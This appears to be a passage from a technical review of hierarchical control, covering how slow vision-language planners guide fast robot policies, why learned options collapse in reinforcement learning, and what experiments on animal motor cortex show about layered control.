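With λ = 0.1, a warning of 100 steps for bends, no other delays, and bumps as large as the bends, the best reflex takes about 3.8 steps and uses 0.38 bits per step. The best planning loop takes all 100 steps and uses 10 bits per step. Their combined worst error is about 7.1. If both loops had to have the same speed and accuracy, it would be at least about 9.8.

The nerves that control the eyes fit this pattern. The nerve from the balance organs has about 20,000 fairly thick fibres, and the reflex that steadies the eyes takes about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thinner fibres, and visual tracking takes about 100 milliseconds. If a person holds their head still and moves a hand from side to side, the hand starts to blur at one or two cycles a second, but if they hold the hand still and shake their head, it blurs only above about 20 cycles a second.

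Nakahira and colleagues also asked four people to follow a winding trail on a screen with a steering wheel, which a motor jolted to imitate bumps. The errors with bumps and bends together resembled the sum of the errors with each alone, as the model predicts, although the correlation was only 0.57. In a second experiment, they added delay, made the steering coarser, or did both, and the errors from delay and coarser steering were again roughly additive.

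In this model, the two loops add their corrections together, and neither sends the other an instruction. The model therefore supports giving predictable changes to the slow controller and surprises to the fast one, but it does not show how detailed a signal between them should be.

### Fast controllers under slow guidance

This problem is worse for robots with large VLMs, because a VLM can take a second or more to respond. In *HiRT* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a VLM with seven billion parameters slowly updated a latent code, while a much smaller policy used the latest code and fresh camera images to move a robot arm. The system ran at 9.8 Hz, compared with 4.1 Hz for a flat VLA. When the objects stayed still, HiRT succeeded in 70.0 per cent of trials on the real arm and the flat VLA in 71.3. When the target moved at one centimetre a second, HiRT succeeded in 75 per cent and the flat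 VLA in 48.

The target moved only about 2.4 millimetres in one cycle of the flat VLA, so slow reactions may not explain the whole difference. HiRT also finished the same task with a stationary object in 6.2 seconds instead of 9.3, which would give a moving object less time to move away. A high control frequency was not enough on its own, since RT-1, a small flat policy that could run at 20.1 Hz, succeeded with moving objects in only 18 per cent of trials.

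HiRT's results also show how quickly a learned code can become outdated. With a new code at every step, the system succeeded in 94.2 per cent of trials on familiar tasks but ran at only 2.0 Hz. With a new code every sixth step, it ran at 13.4 Hz, but success fell to 63.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had already reduced this loss by sometimes giving the VLM an older image during training, which taught the small policy to work with outdated codes. Without this training, success fell to 52.2 per cent. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a more direct remedy: the fast part of the model also receives the measured age of the slow part's output and can learn to allow for it.

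An instruction written as a sentence may remain useful for longer. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes Instruct-to-Act, a system for video games and other simulated worlds. A vision-language model writes instructions such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe", and a fast controller carries them out. The controller estimates whether it has finished each instruction, and it can also act without an instruction.

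Tang and colleagues let the controller play, had GPT-4o describe short stretches of its play as instructions, and trained the controller to repeat those actions when given the descriptions. They labelled only half of the recorded play, so the controller also learned to act alone. On a Minecraft task that awards points for progress towards finding a diamond, the controller scored 8.2 alone, GPT-4o scored 10.4 when it chose every action, and the two together scored 11.7. In Pico Park, a cooperative puzzle game, the corresponding scores were 30.7, 50.3 and 70.1.

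Tang and colleagues compared a system that kept playing while the VLM was thinking with one that waited for each new instruction:

| | Minecraft, playing on | Minecraft, waiting | Overcooked, playing on | Overcooked, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of a new instruction (steps) | 51.2 | 0 | 165.1 | 0 |
| Game steps per second | 37.5 | 13.4 | 169.9 | 92.7 |

Both ages, although they look very different, amount to roughly one second, about the time the VLM took to respond. The controller kept following its previous instruction in the meantime, so the delay affected the choice of the next task but not the control of individual movements.

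They also varied when the VLM sent instructions in Minecraft. With GPT-4o, the score was 9.60 when the VLM sent an instruction every 16 steps, and 10.75 when it sent one only if it was sufficiently uncertain and at least 32 steps had passed. Two other VLMs showed the same pattern, so sending fewer instructions at better moments seems to have helped, although the paper gives no measure of the variation between runs. Instructions that stay in force longer need to be clear. The controller's most common failures followed vague instructions such as "explore a bit more", which could leave it behaving poorly until a better one arrived.

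### When the planner should issue the next command

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the timing of commands to a two-armed robot. Their paper, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, uses one control loop to describe many existing systems. The system takes an image, may convert it into a written description, and adds it to a memory of recent events. A vision-language model (VLM) uses this information and the overall task to write a command. A vision-language-action model (VLA) then carries out the command, using a new image for each action, until a termination condition is met and the loop restarts.

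They ran most of their tests in simulation, with five tasks in each of three groups and 200 trials per task. Short tasks required one action, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Long tasks required several, and reasoning tasks gave indirect instructions such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". The robot had two minutes for each trial. The researchers compared three termination conditions, with these success rates:

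| When the VLM writes a new command | Short tasks (%) | Long tasks (%) | Reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 8 seconds | 75.81 | 52.36 | 72.62 |
| When a success detector judges the last command complete | 74.65 | 57.39 | 80.89 |
| After a time that the VLM predicted in advance | 72.16 | 43.50 | 72.27 |

The standard errors are about 1 to 1.5 points. Timing made little difference on short tasks, which need no sequence of commands. The VLM's predictions worked worst on long tasks, probably because the VLA's behaviour varies too much to predict how long a command will take.

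The success detector did best overall, but it was another VLM with access to the simulator's record of which objects were touching. When the researchers made 10 per cent of its judgements wrong, the system did no worse. At higher error rates, false reports of success hurt performance badly because the VLM moved on before the robot had finished. Missed successes did less harm, but the researchers made each error independent of the last, so the detector soon had another chance to notice the success. A real detector might miss the same success repeatedly.

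For a fixed timer, Hu and colleagues recommend a new command every 4 to 8 seconds. With longer intervals, the robot ran out of time on tasks with several steps. Shorter intervals generally improved success a little but required more calls to the VLM, so the recommendation is a compromise between success and computation. It applies to scenes where nothing moves except the robot and the objects it handles. They also treated delay as unimportant. A robot catching a moving object would need faster guidance or a more capable low-level controller. For comparison, the VLM in Figure's Helix sent a new code 7 to 9 times a second.

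The choice of VLA mattered more than the size of the VLM. The next comparison used the 8-second timer throughout. "Reasoning" here means the VLM worked through the problem internally before writing a command.

| High-level model | Low-level model | Short tasks (%) | Long tasks (%) | Reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 3B VLA | 70.48 | 48.73 | 58.51 |
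| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 3B VLA | 74.44 | 58.21 | 75.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 3B VLA | 72.63 | 47.02 | 71.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 3B VLA | 75.81 | 52.36 | 72.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 3B VLA | 70.10 | 53.06 | 74.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 1B VLA | 63.40 | 41.30 | 66.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 1B VLA, further trained in the simulator | 54.60 | 7.50 | 43.00 |

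With reasoning switched on, the smallest VLM did about as well as the largest. Reducing the VLA from three billion parameters to one billion lowered success in every group. Training the small VLA further on demonstrations from the test environment reduced its success on long tasks from 41.30 to 7.50 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of steerability, since such training often makes a VLA worse at following reworded commands. The training could also have damaged other abilities, because success on short tasks fell too.

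They then repeated the comparison with different models and tasks. Qwen planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded in 76.0, 70.7 and 73.3 per cent of trials. Training the VLA π0.5 on a single instruction, which made it less responsive to others, reduced success from 73.3 to 32.0 per cent. This is better evidence that steerability matters, because the training targeted it directly. Sending a new command every few seconds helps little if the VLA keeps doing what it did before.

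With the best settings combined, the simulated hierarchy completed 67.08 per cent of long tasks, compared with 40.56 for a simple hierarchy and 25.30 for the VLA alone. On a real robot, the corresponding systems placed 12, 9 and 3 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly. Small differences on the long tasks should be treated with caution, because Hu and colleagues report 52.36 per cent for their standard system in most comparisons but 58.21 for what appears to be the same system in a test of memory, a gap as large as the success detector's advantage over the timer.

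### When frequent changes do harm

The data-rate theorem assumes that the low-level controller uses every message perfectly, so a more frequent signal can only help. A controller that has to learn what the messages mean may do better if the messages change less often. *Select-to-Act* (2026) describes a system that keeps each instruction fixed for a set number of steps, so the low-level policy has a stable target while it learns.

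Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, tested this in a network that solves puzzles made of coloured grids. The network has a slow module and a fast one, which both work on internal states rather than on a body. Chadha had the slow module issue subgoals as directions, as in FeUdal Networks, and rewarded the fast module for moving its internal state in those directions. The runs below differ only in how many steps each subgoal lasted. Loss measures the error in the network's answers, so lower is better.

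| How long each subgoal lasted | Training loss |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.674 |
| No subgoals | 1.640 |
| 2 steps | 1.638 |
| 3 steps | 1.544 |

Changing the subgoal at every step was worse than having no subgoal. When each subgoal was kept for three to eight steps, the loss stayed between 1.544 and 1.590, so keeping a subgoal too long did much less harm than replacing it too soon. Chadha attributes this to the fast module needing several steps in one direction to build up a useful sequence of changes.

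The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The table shows losses on the training puzzles, and most come from a single run. Chadha repeated the three-step version with five random seeds, and the losses averaged 1.595, with a standard deviation of 0.045 and a range from 1.540 to 1.662. The 1.544 in the table is therefore close to the best of the five, and the worst was higher than the 1.640 without subgoals. Chadha did not repeat the one-step version or the version without subgoals. On separate puzzles, the three-step subgoals lowered the loss only from 2.316 to 2.308.

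## When detailed control leaves the lower level nothing to decide

Control is at its most frequent and detailed when a high-level controller sends a new motor command at every step. Merel, Botvinick and Wayne warned that this kind of micromanagement makes the lower level redundant, but they did not define redundancy. An exact definition is useful because many detailed signals don't make the lower level redundant.

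### A test for redundancy

The definition uses entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. Let *a* be the action, *g* the signal and $o_L$ the low-level controller's own observations, including any that it remembers. The conditional mutual information between the action and the observations, given the signal, is

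$$I(a; o_L \mid g) = H(a \mid g) - H(a \mid g, o_L)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows only the signal. The second is what remains when they also know the observations. If the two are equal, knowing the observations does not reduce the uncertainty, and the low-level controller decides nothing.

In the reverse case, the signal and the observations swap roles. If $I(a; g \mid o_L)$ is zero, the action depends only on the observations, so the high-level controller's signal has no effect on it.

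Suppose a walking robot's foot slips at random on one step in ten. Before each step, the high-level controller orders a step left or straight ahead, each half the time. A sensor in the foot detects any slip in time for the leg to react.

| What the low-level controller does | Effect of its observations (bits per step) | Effect of the signal (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the torques in the signal, even if the foot slips | 0 | 1 |
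| Steps in the ordered direction, but makes a fixed recovery step after a slip | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| Always steps straight ahead, but makes a fixed recovery step after a slip | 0.47 | 0 |

The controller in the first row is redundant, and the signal in the last row has no effect. In the middle row, someone who knows the order has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, about whether the foot will slip. The order affects nine steps in ten, so it contributes 0.9 bits.

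These numbers measure how much the action varies, not how important that variation is. If the foot slipped once in a thousand steps, the effect of the observations would drop to about 0.01 bits, but the recovery step might still prevent every fall.

The test can also mislead when both levels have the same information. If the high-level controller detected every slip and reported it in the signal, the low-level controller's sensor would add no information, and the first measure would be zero even if the leg was responding to that sensor. To find out whether it was, an engineer would have to change the sensor reading while keeping the signal fixed. Shared information can also leave a signal with no effect, as when agents learn to ignore coarse instructions that they can guess from an image.

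The lower level can still have something to decide when it receives a detailed signal. For example, a tracker may receive a complete reference motion, but its motor commands still depend on the errors it senses. The first measure reaches zero only when the signal fixes the motor commands themselves, either one at a time or as a sequence to play back.

Even then, the low-level controller may usefully convert units or coordinates. Suppose the signal specifies a 90-degree knee bend, and the motor divides a full turn into 4,096 counts. A converter turns the 90 degrees into 1,024 counts. It makes no choices, but it lets engineers fit a different motor without changing the high-level controller. Some conversions also use observations. Converting "one metre north" into "one metre to the left" requires the robot's heading, though few people would call the result a decision. A value above zero therefore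 shows that the lower level contributes information, but not necessarily that it exercises judgement.

### How options collapse

Training can make one level of a hierarchy redundant, though engineers rarely intend this. The best-known examples come from the option-critic architecture, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced in 2017. It learns a set of options, including their termination conditions, from the task reward alone. According to *Attention Option-Critic* (2022), it eventually either relies on a single option or keeps ending options and switching to others. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that both outcomes amount to ordinary flat learning. If one option covers the whole task, there is only one policy, and if every option lasts for one action, the high-level controller is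 in effect choosing the actions.

If the high-level controller always chooses the same option, its signal gives the lower level no information. Options that last only one step make the lower level nearly redundant, but they leave it nothing to decide only if each option always produces the same action.

The task reward does little to prevent this. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that single actions are enough to solve any standard reinforcement learning problem optimally, so options that are trained only to increase the return tend to disappear. The rule for learning when to stop adds to the problem. It uses the advantage of the current option *ω* in state *s*:

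$$A(s, \omega) = Q(s, \omega) - V(s)$$

*Q* is the expected return from continuing with the option, and *V* is the expected return if the high-level controller chooses again. The option becomes less likely to stop in that state if the advantage is positive, and more likely if it is negative. But choosing again is rarely much worse than continuing, because the high-level controller can pick the same option.

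Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9.9, and the high-level controller picks the better one 95 per cent of the time. Choosing again is then worth 9.995 on average. The better option is worth only 0.005 more than choosing again, while the other is worth 0.095 less. The pressure to stop the slightly worse option is therefore 19 times the pressure to continue with the better one, and small errors in the estimates could easily reverse the order of the two options.

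Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, proposed a remedy called a deliberation cost. The agent receives a penalty *η* whenever an option stops, and the learning rule uses *A* + *η* in place of *A*. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would turn the disadvantage of 0.095 into an advantage of 0.105, so the agent would keep the slightly worse option. If that option were worth only 9, its disadvantage of 0.95 would exceed the penalty, and the agent would still learn to stop it.

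The charge represents the computation needed to choose an option, which may involve a large network or a simulation. Running an option that has already been chosen is assumed to cost almost nothing extra. If an option continues at each step with probability *κ*, the average charge per step is

$$(1 - \gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

With *γ* = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs the full charge at every step, while one that continues with probability 0.9 incurs about 11 per cent of it.

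Harb and colleagues tested this on Atari games. Without a penalty for ending an option, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted one step. Adding the penalty made options last much longer. In *Amidar*, where the player moves along a grid of paths, options then ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction.

| Agent | *Amidar* | *Asterix* | *Breakout* | *Hero* |
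|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no charge | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Options, charge of 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Options, charge of 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| Flat agent (A3C) | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |

A penalty of 0.02 improved the score in all four games, but a slightly larger one lost much of the gain in three of them. Both versions counted only the immediate penalty. A version that also counted later penalties scored zero in *Hero* with a penalty of 0.005. The flat agent beat the best version in the table in three games, although its scores came from games with different starting positions and may not be directly comparable. The penalty clearly prevented collapse, but these scores are not clear evidence that options were better than a flat policy.

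The right charge also depends on the size of the rewards, so engineers have to tune it for each task. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replaced the fixed charge with the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of its best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. In the example, the charge would be 0.1 for stopping the option worth 10 and zero for stopping the one worth 9.9. If the agent learned this charge by maximizing its return after charges, it would set every charge to zero, so Ammoura and colleagues train the charge separately to match the gap in value.

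They tested the method in a simulated pinball task in which the target moved after 250 episodes. In the first ten episodes with the new target, the agent succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for an agent with a fixed penalty for ending an option. Such a penalty can evidently keep an agent on the wrong option when the task changes.

### Whether to remove the redundant level

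If training tends to turn a hierarchy into a flat controller, engineers might do better to start with a flat one. A flat policy with the same observations and memory can reproduce anything a two-level system does, so a hierarchy cannot raise the best achievable performance, though it can make good behaviour easier to learn.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) separated four possible benefits of hierarchy. They used four simulated ant tasks of the kind on which the goal-passing system HIRO had easily beaten flat agents. Signals that last several steps might make training easier or exploration wider. Signals with a useful meaning, such as positions instead of joint torques, might also bring either benefit.

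One experiment separated the effects of training and exploration by training a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent chose joint torques directly, without goals, and learned from 70 per cent its own experience and 30 per cent HIRO's. With rewards summed over three steps, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the simple maze. A flat agent with the same multi-step rewards but without HIRO's experience made almost no progress. A flat agent could therefore learn these tasks without goals, but only if it had good experience to learn from.

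The next step was to obtain good experience without a hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues designed two methods:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one flat agent to earn the task reward and another to reach random positions. Every few steps, the system picks one of them to control the ant, choosing the reward-seeking agent 80 per cent of the time.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five flat agents to earn the task reward and picks one at random every few steps.

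Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchies on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse when the ant had to push a block out of its way. Switching agents at every step was usually worse than letting each one continue for a while.

A random walk shows how persistence helps an agent explore. An agent that moves one metre left or right at random will typically be about 10 metres from its starting point after 100 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it will typically be about 32 metres away after the same number of steps, and will have explored much more of its surroundings. A low-level controller that needs a new instruction for every action does not produce this persistence.

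Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from exploration. However, their flat methods kept some of the structure of a hierarchy by using several policies, and merging the separate networks into one reduced performance. The researchers also trained each agent for a single task, so the experiments did not test whether a low-level controller is useful for later tasks.

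A theoretical analysis points the same way. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, studied tasks with predictable outcomes, a limited set of actions and a reward only at the goal. They found that skills help an agent explore more than they help it learn from experience it already has. They measured the difficulty of learning from experience as

$$\text{number of available actions} \times \text{average length of the shortest solution}$$

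Suppose an agent has four actions and needs 12 steps on average, for a difficulty of 4 × 12 = 48. Adding a skill gives it five choices. If the skill cuts the average solution to 8 steps, the difficulty falls to 40, but if it cuts the average only to 10, the difficulty rises to 50.

The simplest skill is a macroaction, a fixed sequence of actions that ignores everything the agent observes along the way. It is strictly redundant, because the signal that starts it determines every action. Li and colleagues proved that adding macroactions makes both exploration and learning harder in some environments, so a level that cannot respond to its observations may be worse than no level.

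### Hierarchies trained on billions of steps

The ant experiments used 10 million steps of training. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argued in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* that hierarchical agents had never been trained on the scale routine for flat ones. Training them in parallel is hard because different agents in a batch may be following different options at the same moment. The researchers put all the policies into a single network and used an extra input to select one. Their system, SOL, ran about 35 to 580 times faster than earlier hierarchical methods.

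SOL trained for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. One option learned to raise the game score and the other to restore the character's health. The high-level controller, which was rewarded only for the score, chose an option and how long to run it, up to 128 steps. SOL clearly outscored the flat agents with all three characters tested and was still improving when training ended.

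A flat agent that received rewards for both health and score did no better than one that received only the score, so the extra reward for health does not explain the result by itself. Henaff and colleagues suggest that a constant reward for health discouraged that agent from fighting and exploring. SOL could switch between pursuing health and pursuing score. Its high-level controller chose the health option more often when health was low, and 96 per cent of the time when the character was at its lowest experience level.

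Three smaller tasks show where this ability matters:

- In TreasureDash, an agent has 40 steps to collect gold and reach a staircase. It earns 20 points if it only collects gold or only takes the stairs. The best plan is to collect eight pieces of gold in 16 steps and then turn back, for 28 points. SOL came close to 28, while the other agents scored less.
- In ZombieHorde, an agent must retreat to heal between fights, and healing earns no immediate points. The other agents stopped improving after about five kills, but SOL went on to defeat many more zombies.
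- In a maze where the agent had to move away from the goal before it could reach it, SOL succeeded about 70 per cent of the time and the others never did. Flat agents solved the standard mazes when they had enough training.

A hierarchical version whose options received only the task reward did no better than the flat agents. SOL gave each option its own objective, so each had something different to learn. Henaff and colleagues measured the overlap between the options' actions on a scale from 0 (independent behaviour) to 1 (complete redundancy). It was 0.02 in TreasureDash, 0.15 in ZombieHorde and 0.39 in NetHack.

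SOL's options did not shrink to single steps either. Running an option once for 16 steps earns about the same reward as running it twice for eight steps each, so the shorter length has no reward advantage. Training also included a bonus for varied choices, which discouraged the high-level controller from settling on very short options.

These results show that a good hierarchy can beat a flat agent even after very long training, which is consistent with the claim that exploration is the main benefit. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) extended SOL in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* so that the high-level controller could mix several rewards in different proportions. One mixture might favour exploring new parts of the dungeon while giving some weight to better armour. They trained agents on NetHack for 40 billion steps and scored them on how much of the dungeon they revealed, because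 an agent can raise the usual game score without making progress. The new system learned more slowly at first, but it overtook the others after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead of both SOL and the flat agents.

Matthews and colleagues then varied how heavily the high-level controller discounted future rewards, and this had little effect. The effect should have been large if the hierarchy helped mainly by planning further ahead. Even a fairly short-sighted high-level controller beat a flat agent that gave much more weight to the distant future. The researchers concluded that the gain came from exploration.

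They also found that adding more types of reward generally improved their system but made SOL worse. With five rewards and three possible weights for each, their high-level controller could send 243 combinations, some of them equivalent, while SOL could only choose one reward at a time. The richer signal did not make the low-level controller redundant, because it changed what that controller pursued but still left it to choose individual actions.

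Neither study tried Explore & Exploit or Switching Ensemble on NetHack, so a flat agent with better exploration might still catch up. The case for removing a level is strongest when that level meets the strict condition in every situation and performs no useful conversion. Poor results from a hierarchy are a weaker reason to remove a level, because the options may lack good objectives.

### What else micromanagement costs

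A low-level controller that only applies torques chosen by the high-level controller learns nothing that can be reused on another task. When Heess and colleagues attached new high-level controllers to their simulated snake, the snake could already swim. If its low-level controller had only relayed motor commands, each new high-level controller would have had to learn swimming as well as the task. Comparisons on a single task don't measure this repeated learning.

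Such detailed control also leaves the robot unable to react when the connection freezes. A redundant low-level controller keeps applying the last torques it received, even if the foot slips, because by definition its observations cannot change its actions. Engineers can add a fallback, such as lowering the body to the ground when messages stop. The lower level then has some behaviour of its own and is no longer completely redundant.

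Finally, the high-level controller has to make every decision. To match the controller in the middle row of the first table, it would need to detect every slip, send about 1.37 bits per step instead of one, and respond before the leg finished moving. If each decision takes a large model a tenth of a second, sending torques 200 times a second would require 20 copies of the model running in parallel, and every command would still be based on sensor readings 20 commands out of date. If the same model sent a goal every four seconds, a single copy would be busy 2.5 per cent of the time.

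## What nervous systems and skilled people show

Animal brains work under similar limits because nerve signals take time to travel. Neuroscientists study the signals that upper levels send to lower ones by imitating them with an electrode, or by removing an upper level and observing what the animal can still do. The highest level in these experiments is usually the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain. It includes the motor cortex, where weak electrical stimulation produces movement. Below the cortex are the basal ganglia, which help select actions, then the brainstem and the spinal cord.

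### Midbrain stimulation and gait

Mark Shik and colleagues carried out one of the best-known experiments in 1966 (Sherman, Fuller and colleagues, 2015, *Anatomical Location of the Mesencephalic Locomotor Region*). They used cats in which a cut through the midbrain had disconnected the cortex from the levels below. When they stimulated a small area just below the cut, the cats walked. The area is about one millimetre in size, according to *The Mesencephalic Locomotor Region* (Noga and Whelan, 2022).

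University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Descending control* explains that the current activates central pattern generators, spinal circuits that produce the rhythm of walking and coordinate the legs. A stronger current makes the steps come faster, and with enough activity the circuits switch from a walk to a gallop, but the current doesn't specify which leg should move next.

The same stimulation can produce different movements in different surroundings. Ryczko reports in *The Mesencephalic Locomotor Region* (2022) that the stimulation makes rats and mice walk on the ground and swim under water.

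A stronger current also spreads further, so it might change the gait by reaching different cells. Researchers have largely answered this objection with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light. In mice, they stimulated only one type of cell in the upper part of the region. Brighter or more frequent flashes made the mice switch from walking and trotting to galloping and bounding. The mice still slowed down and turned as they approached a wall, even though the flashes stayed the same.

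Mitrevica and Murray (2026), in *Distinct descending and biomechanical influences on interlimb coordination in mice*, separated the effect of the signal from that of the body. They held the heads of 20 mice still above a treadmill and stimulated the same cells with 10 to 50 flashes a second. Each additional 10 flashes a second raised the running speed by an average of 4.6 centimetres a second. They then shifted the animals' weight towards the hind legs by raising the head or tilting the treadmill. This reduced the timing gap between the front and hind legs on the same side from half a step cycle to about a quarter, largely regardless of speed. Load on the body therefore determined a detail that the stimulus did not specify.

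These results show that a very simple signal is enough to produce coordinated walking. The brain's normal signal may not always be so simple, because the midbrain region receives input from many other areas and a separate circuit handles steering.

### Cats and dogs without a cortex

*A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) describes how two researchers brought live animals to a medical congress in London in 1881 to settle what the cortex does. Friedrich Goltz presented a dog that could walk and avoid obstacles despite large cortical lesions. David Ferrier presented a monkey paralysed on one side of its body by a lesion in the motor cortex of the opposite hemisphere. Examination of the brains showed that Goltz had removed less of the cortex than he thought, and most of those present sided with Ferrier.

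Later experiments supported much of what Goltz had claimed about dogs. Merel and colleagues describe cats and dogs that behaved almost normally once they had recovered from the removal of their entire cortex. In the first few days after surgery, a cat that walked into a corner kept pushing its head against the wall. Later it turned aside as soon as its whiskers touched an obstacle. Male rodents without a cortex could still mate and father pups.

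This partial autonomy is extensive but has limits. Lopes and colleagues report that cats had lasting difficulty stepping over obstacles after researchers cut two of the main pathways to the spinal cord, one from the cortex and one from the brainstem. When the researchers raised an obstacle, the cats lifted their legs higher than before, but only high enough to have cleared the previous one.

Recordings from intact cats show that many of the cortical neurons that project to the spinal cord are active in time with the steps, even though the spinal cord can produce the rhythm alone. Their activity increases when the cat has to adjust a step to something it sees. The cortex thus seems to modify the movement rather than generate all of it.

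### Learned movements without motor cortex

Walking is largely innate, so the lower levels might need much more guidance for a movement the animal has to learn. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, tested this by training rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. Each rat could find its own way of timing the presses (BrainFacts, *Brain Mechanisms of Skill Learning*), and the rats developed individual routines that they repeated with great precision.

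Kawai and colleagues then removed the motor cortex on both sides. The rats performed their old routines on the first day of renewed training, with no discernible change. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never acquired the precise routines. Olveczky (2015) presented a comparison of 11 such rats with 15 whose motor cortex was intact.

Kawai and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex had "tutored" the circuits below it, which resembles the distillation used for simulated humanoids. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) traced the process to the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia. Silencing the input from motor cortex prevented rats from learning the task but had no effect afterwards. Silencing the input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, disrupted the learned routine, and the rats went back to pressing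 the lever the way rats normally do.

Practice alone does not always make the motor cortex unnecessary. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, trained rats to press three levers in a set order. One group learned a single sequence. A second group learned to produce different sequences, following lights through each sequence for three trials and then repeating it from memory for three more. The second group also practised one fixed sequence in separate sessions.

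| Task | Rats | After removal of motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed sequence, practised alone | 6 | five recovered within days |
| Changing sequences, from lights or memory | 7 | success near chance, with no recovery after a month |
| One fixed sequence, in rats that also practised changing ones | 7 | large drop, with no recovery after further training |

The same rats appear in the second and third rows. They could still press individual levers, so the lesion had not simply paralysed them.

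The difference can be expressed in bits. There were 12 possible sequences, because a rat could start with any of three levers and then choose between the other two at each step. If all 12 are equally likely, selecting one takes

$$\log_2 12 \approx 3.6 \text{ bits}$$

A rat that always performs the same sequence needs none of this information from the higher level, because each press determines the next. In the flexible task, the same press could lead to either of the other two levers, and the lower level did not receive information about which one came next.

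The third row is more surprising because a single signal meaning "perform the usual sequence" could in principle have been enough. The lower circuits had apparently not stored the sequence in a form that they could run alone. Mizes and colleagues reproduced all three results with a neural network in which only the upper part received input from the lights. The lower part learned to take over only when the previous movement reliably predicted the next. They built this division of information into the network, so it offers a possible explanation but not independent evidence.

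Another experiment seems to contradict the idea that learned skills can run without motor cortex. Neuroscience News' *Sensorimotor Cortex Commands the Performance of Skilled Movement* (2016) reports that mice stopped partway through a trained task when researchers temporarily switched off the motor cortex, and continued when it was active again. However, the experiments used different tasks and methods. Lopes and colleagues point out that suddenly silencing one area can disturb the areas connected to it, while a permanent lesion gives the rest of the brain time to stabilize. The permanent lesions show that the remaining circuits can perform some skills alone, but not that they normally do so in an intact brain.

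### Direct control of the fingers

The best biological evidence for detailed signals comes from hands. A general command to grasp does not specify which of many possible combinations of finger movements to use. In most mammals, including cats and rats, fibres from the cortex mainly reach intermediate cells in the spinal cord rather than motor neurons, the cells that drive muscles. According to Lopes and colleagues, only some primates and a few other animals that are good at handling objects, such as raccoons, have direct connections from the cortex to motor neurons.

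In 1968 Donald Lawrence and Henricus Kuypers cut the corticospinal tract, which connects the cortex and spinal cord, on both sides in monkeys. They tested the animals on a board with food in round holes of different sizes. Intact monkeys pinched out each piece with their fingers, but the operated monkeys mostly could not do this and used a coarser grasp. The operated monkeys kept most of their other movements, though they were somewhat slower and less agile.

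This shows that fine finger control needs the tract, but the tract also contains fibres that reach motor neurons only indirectly. *Recovery after brain injury* explains that squirrel monkeys lack direct connections to these neurons, which probably limits separate finger movements. Researchers nevertheless trained them to take food from a well so small that they had to use one or two fingers. Direct connections therefore seem to make fine control easier, but they are not essential for all of it.

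People depend on the tract more than other mammals do. A stroke that damages the motor cortex often causes weakness or paralysis on one side of the body, and fine control may never return. People may be more dependent on the tract because a second pathway, from the brainstem to the spinal cord, is much reduced in humans.

A direct connection from the cortex to motor neurons does not make the lower level redundant, because those neurons also receive input from spinal circuits and from sensors in the muscles. The cortex can influence one finger in detail, but the final muscle contraction still depends on local feedback.

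### Rats on a collapsing obstacle course

Rats have no comparable control of individual fingers, so Lopes and colleagues looked for another function for their motor cortex. They built an obstacle course with steps they could secretly make unstable, one by one. Rats crossed it in the dark to collect water. Eleven had lesions in the forelimb area of the motor cortex, and eleven served as controls.

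Animals with and without an intact forelimb motor cortex crossed equally fast when the steps were stable. They also did equally well after practice on unstable steps, even when every step could give way. When stable and unstable crossings came in random order, both groups adjusted their posture according to what had happened on the previous two crossings, so this adjustment did not require an intact forelimb motor cortex either.

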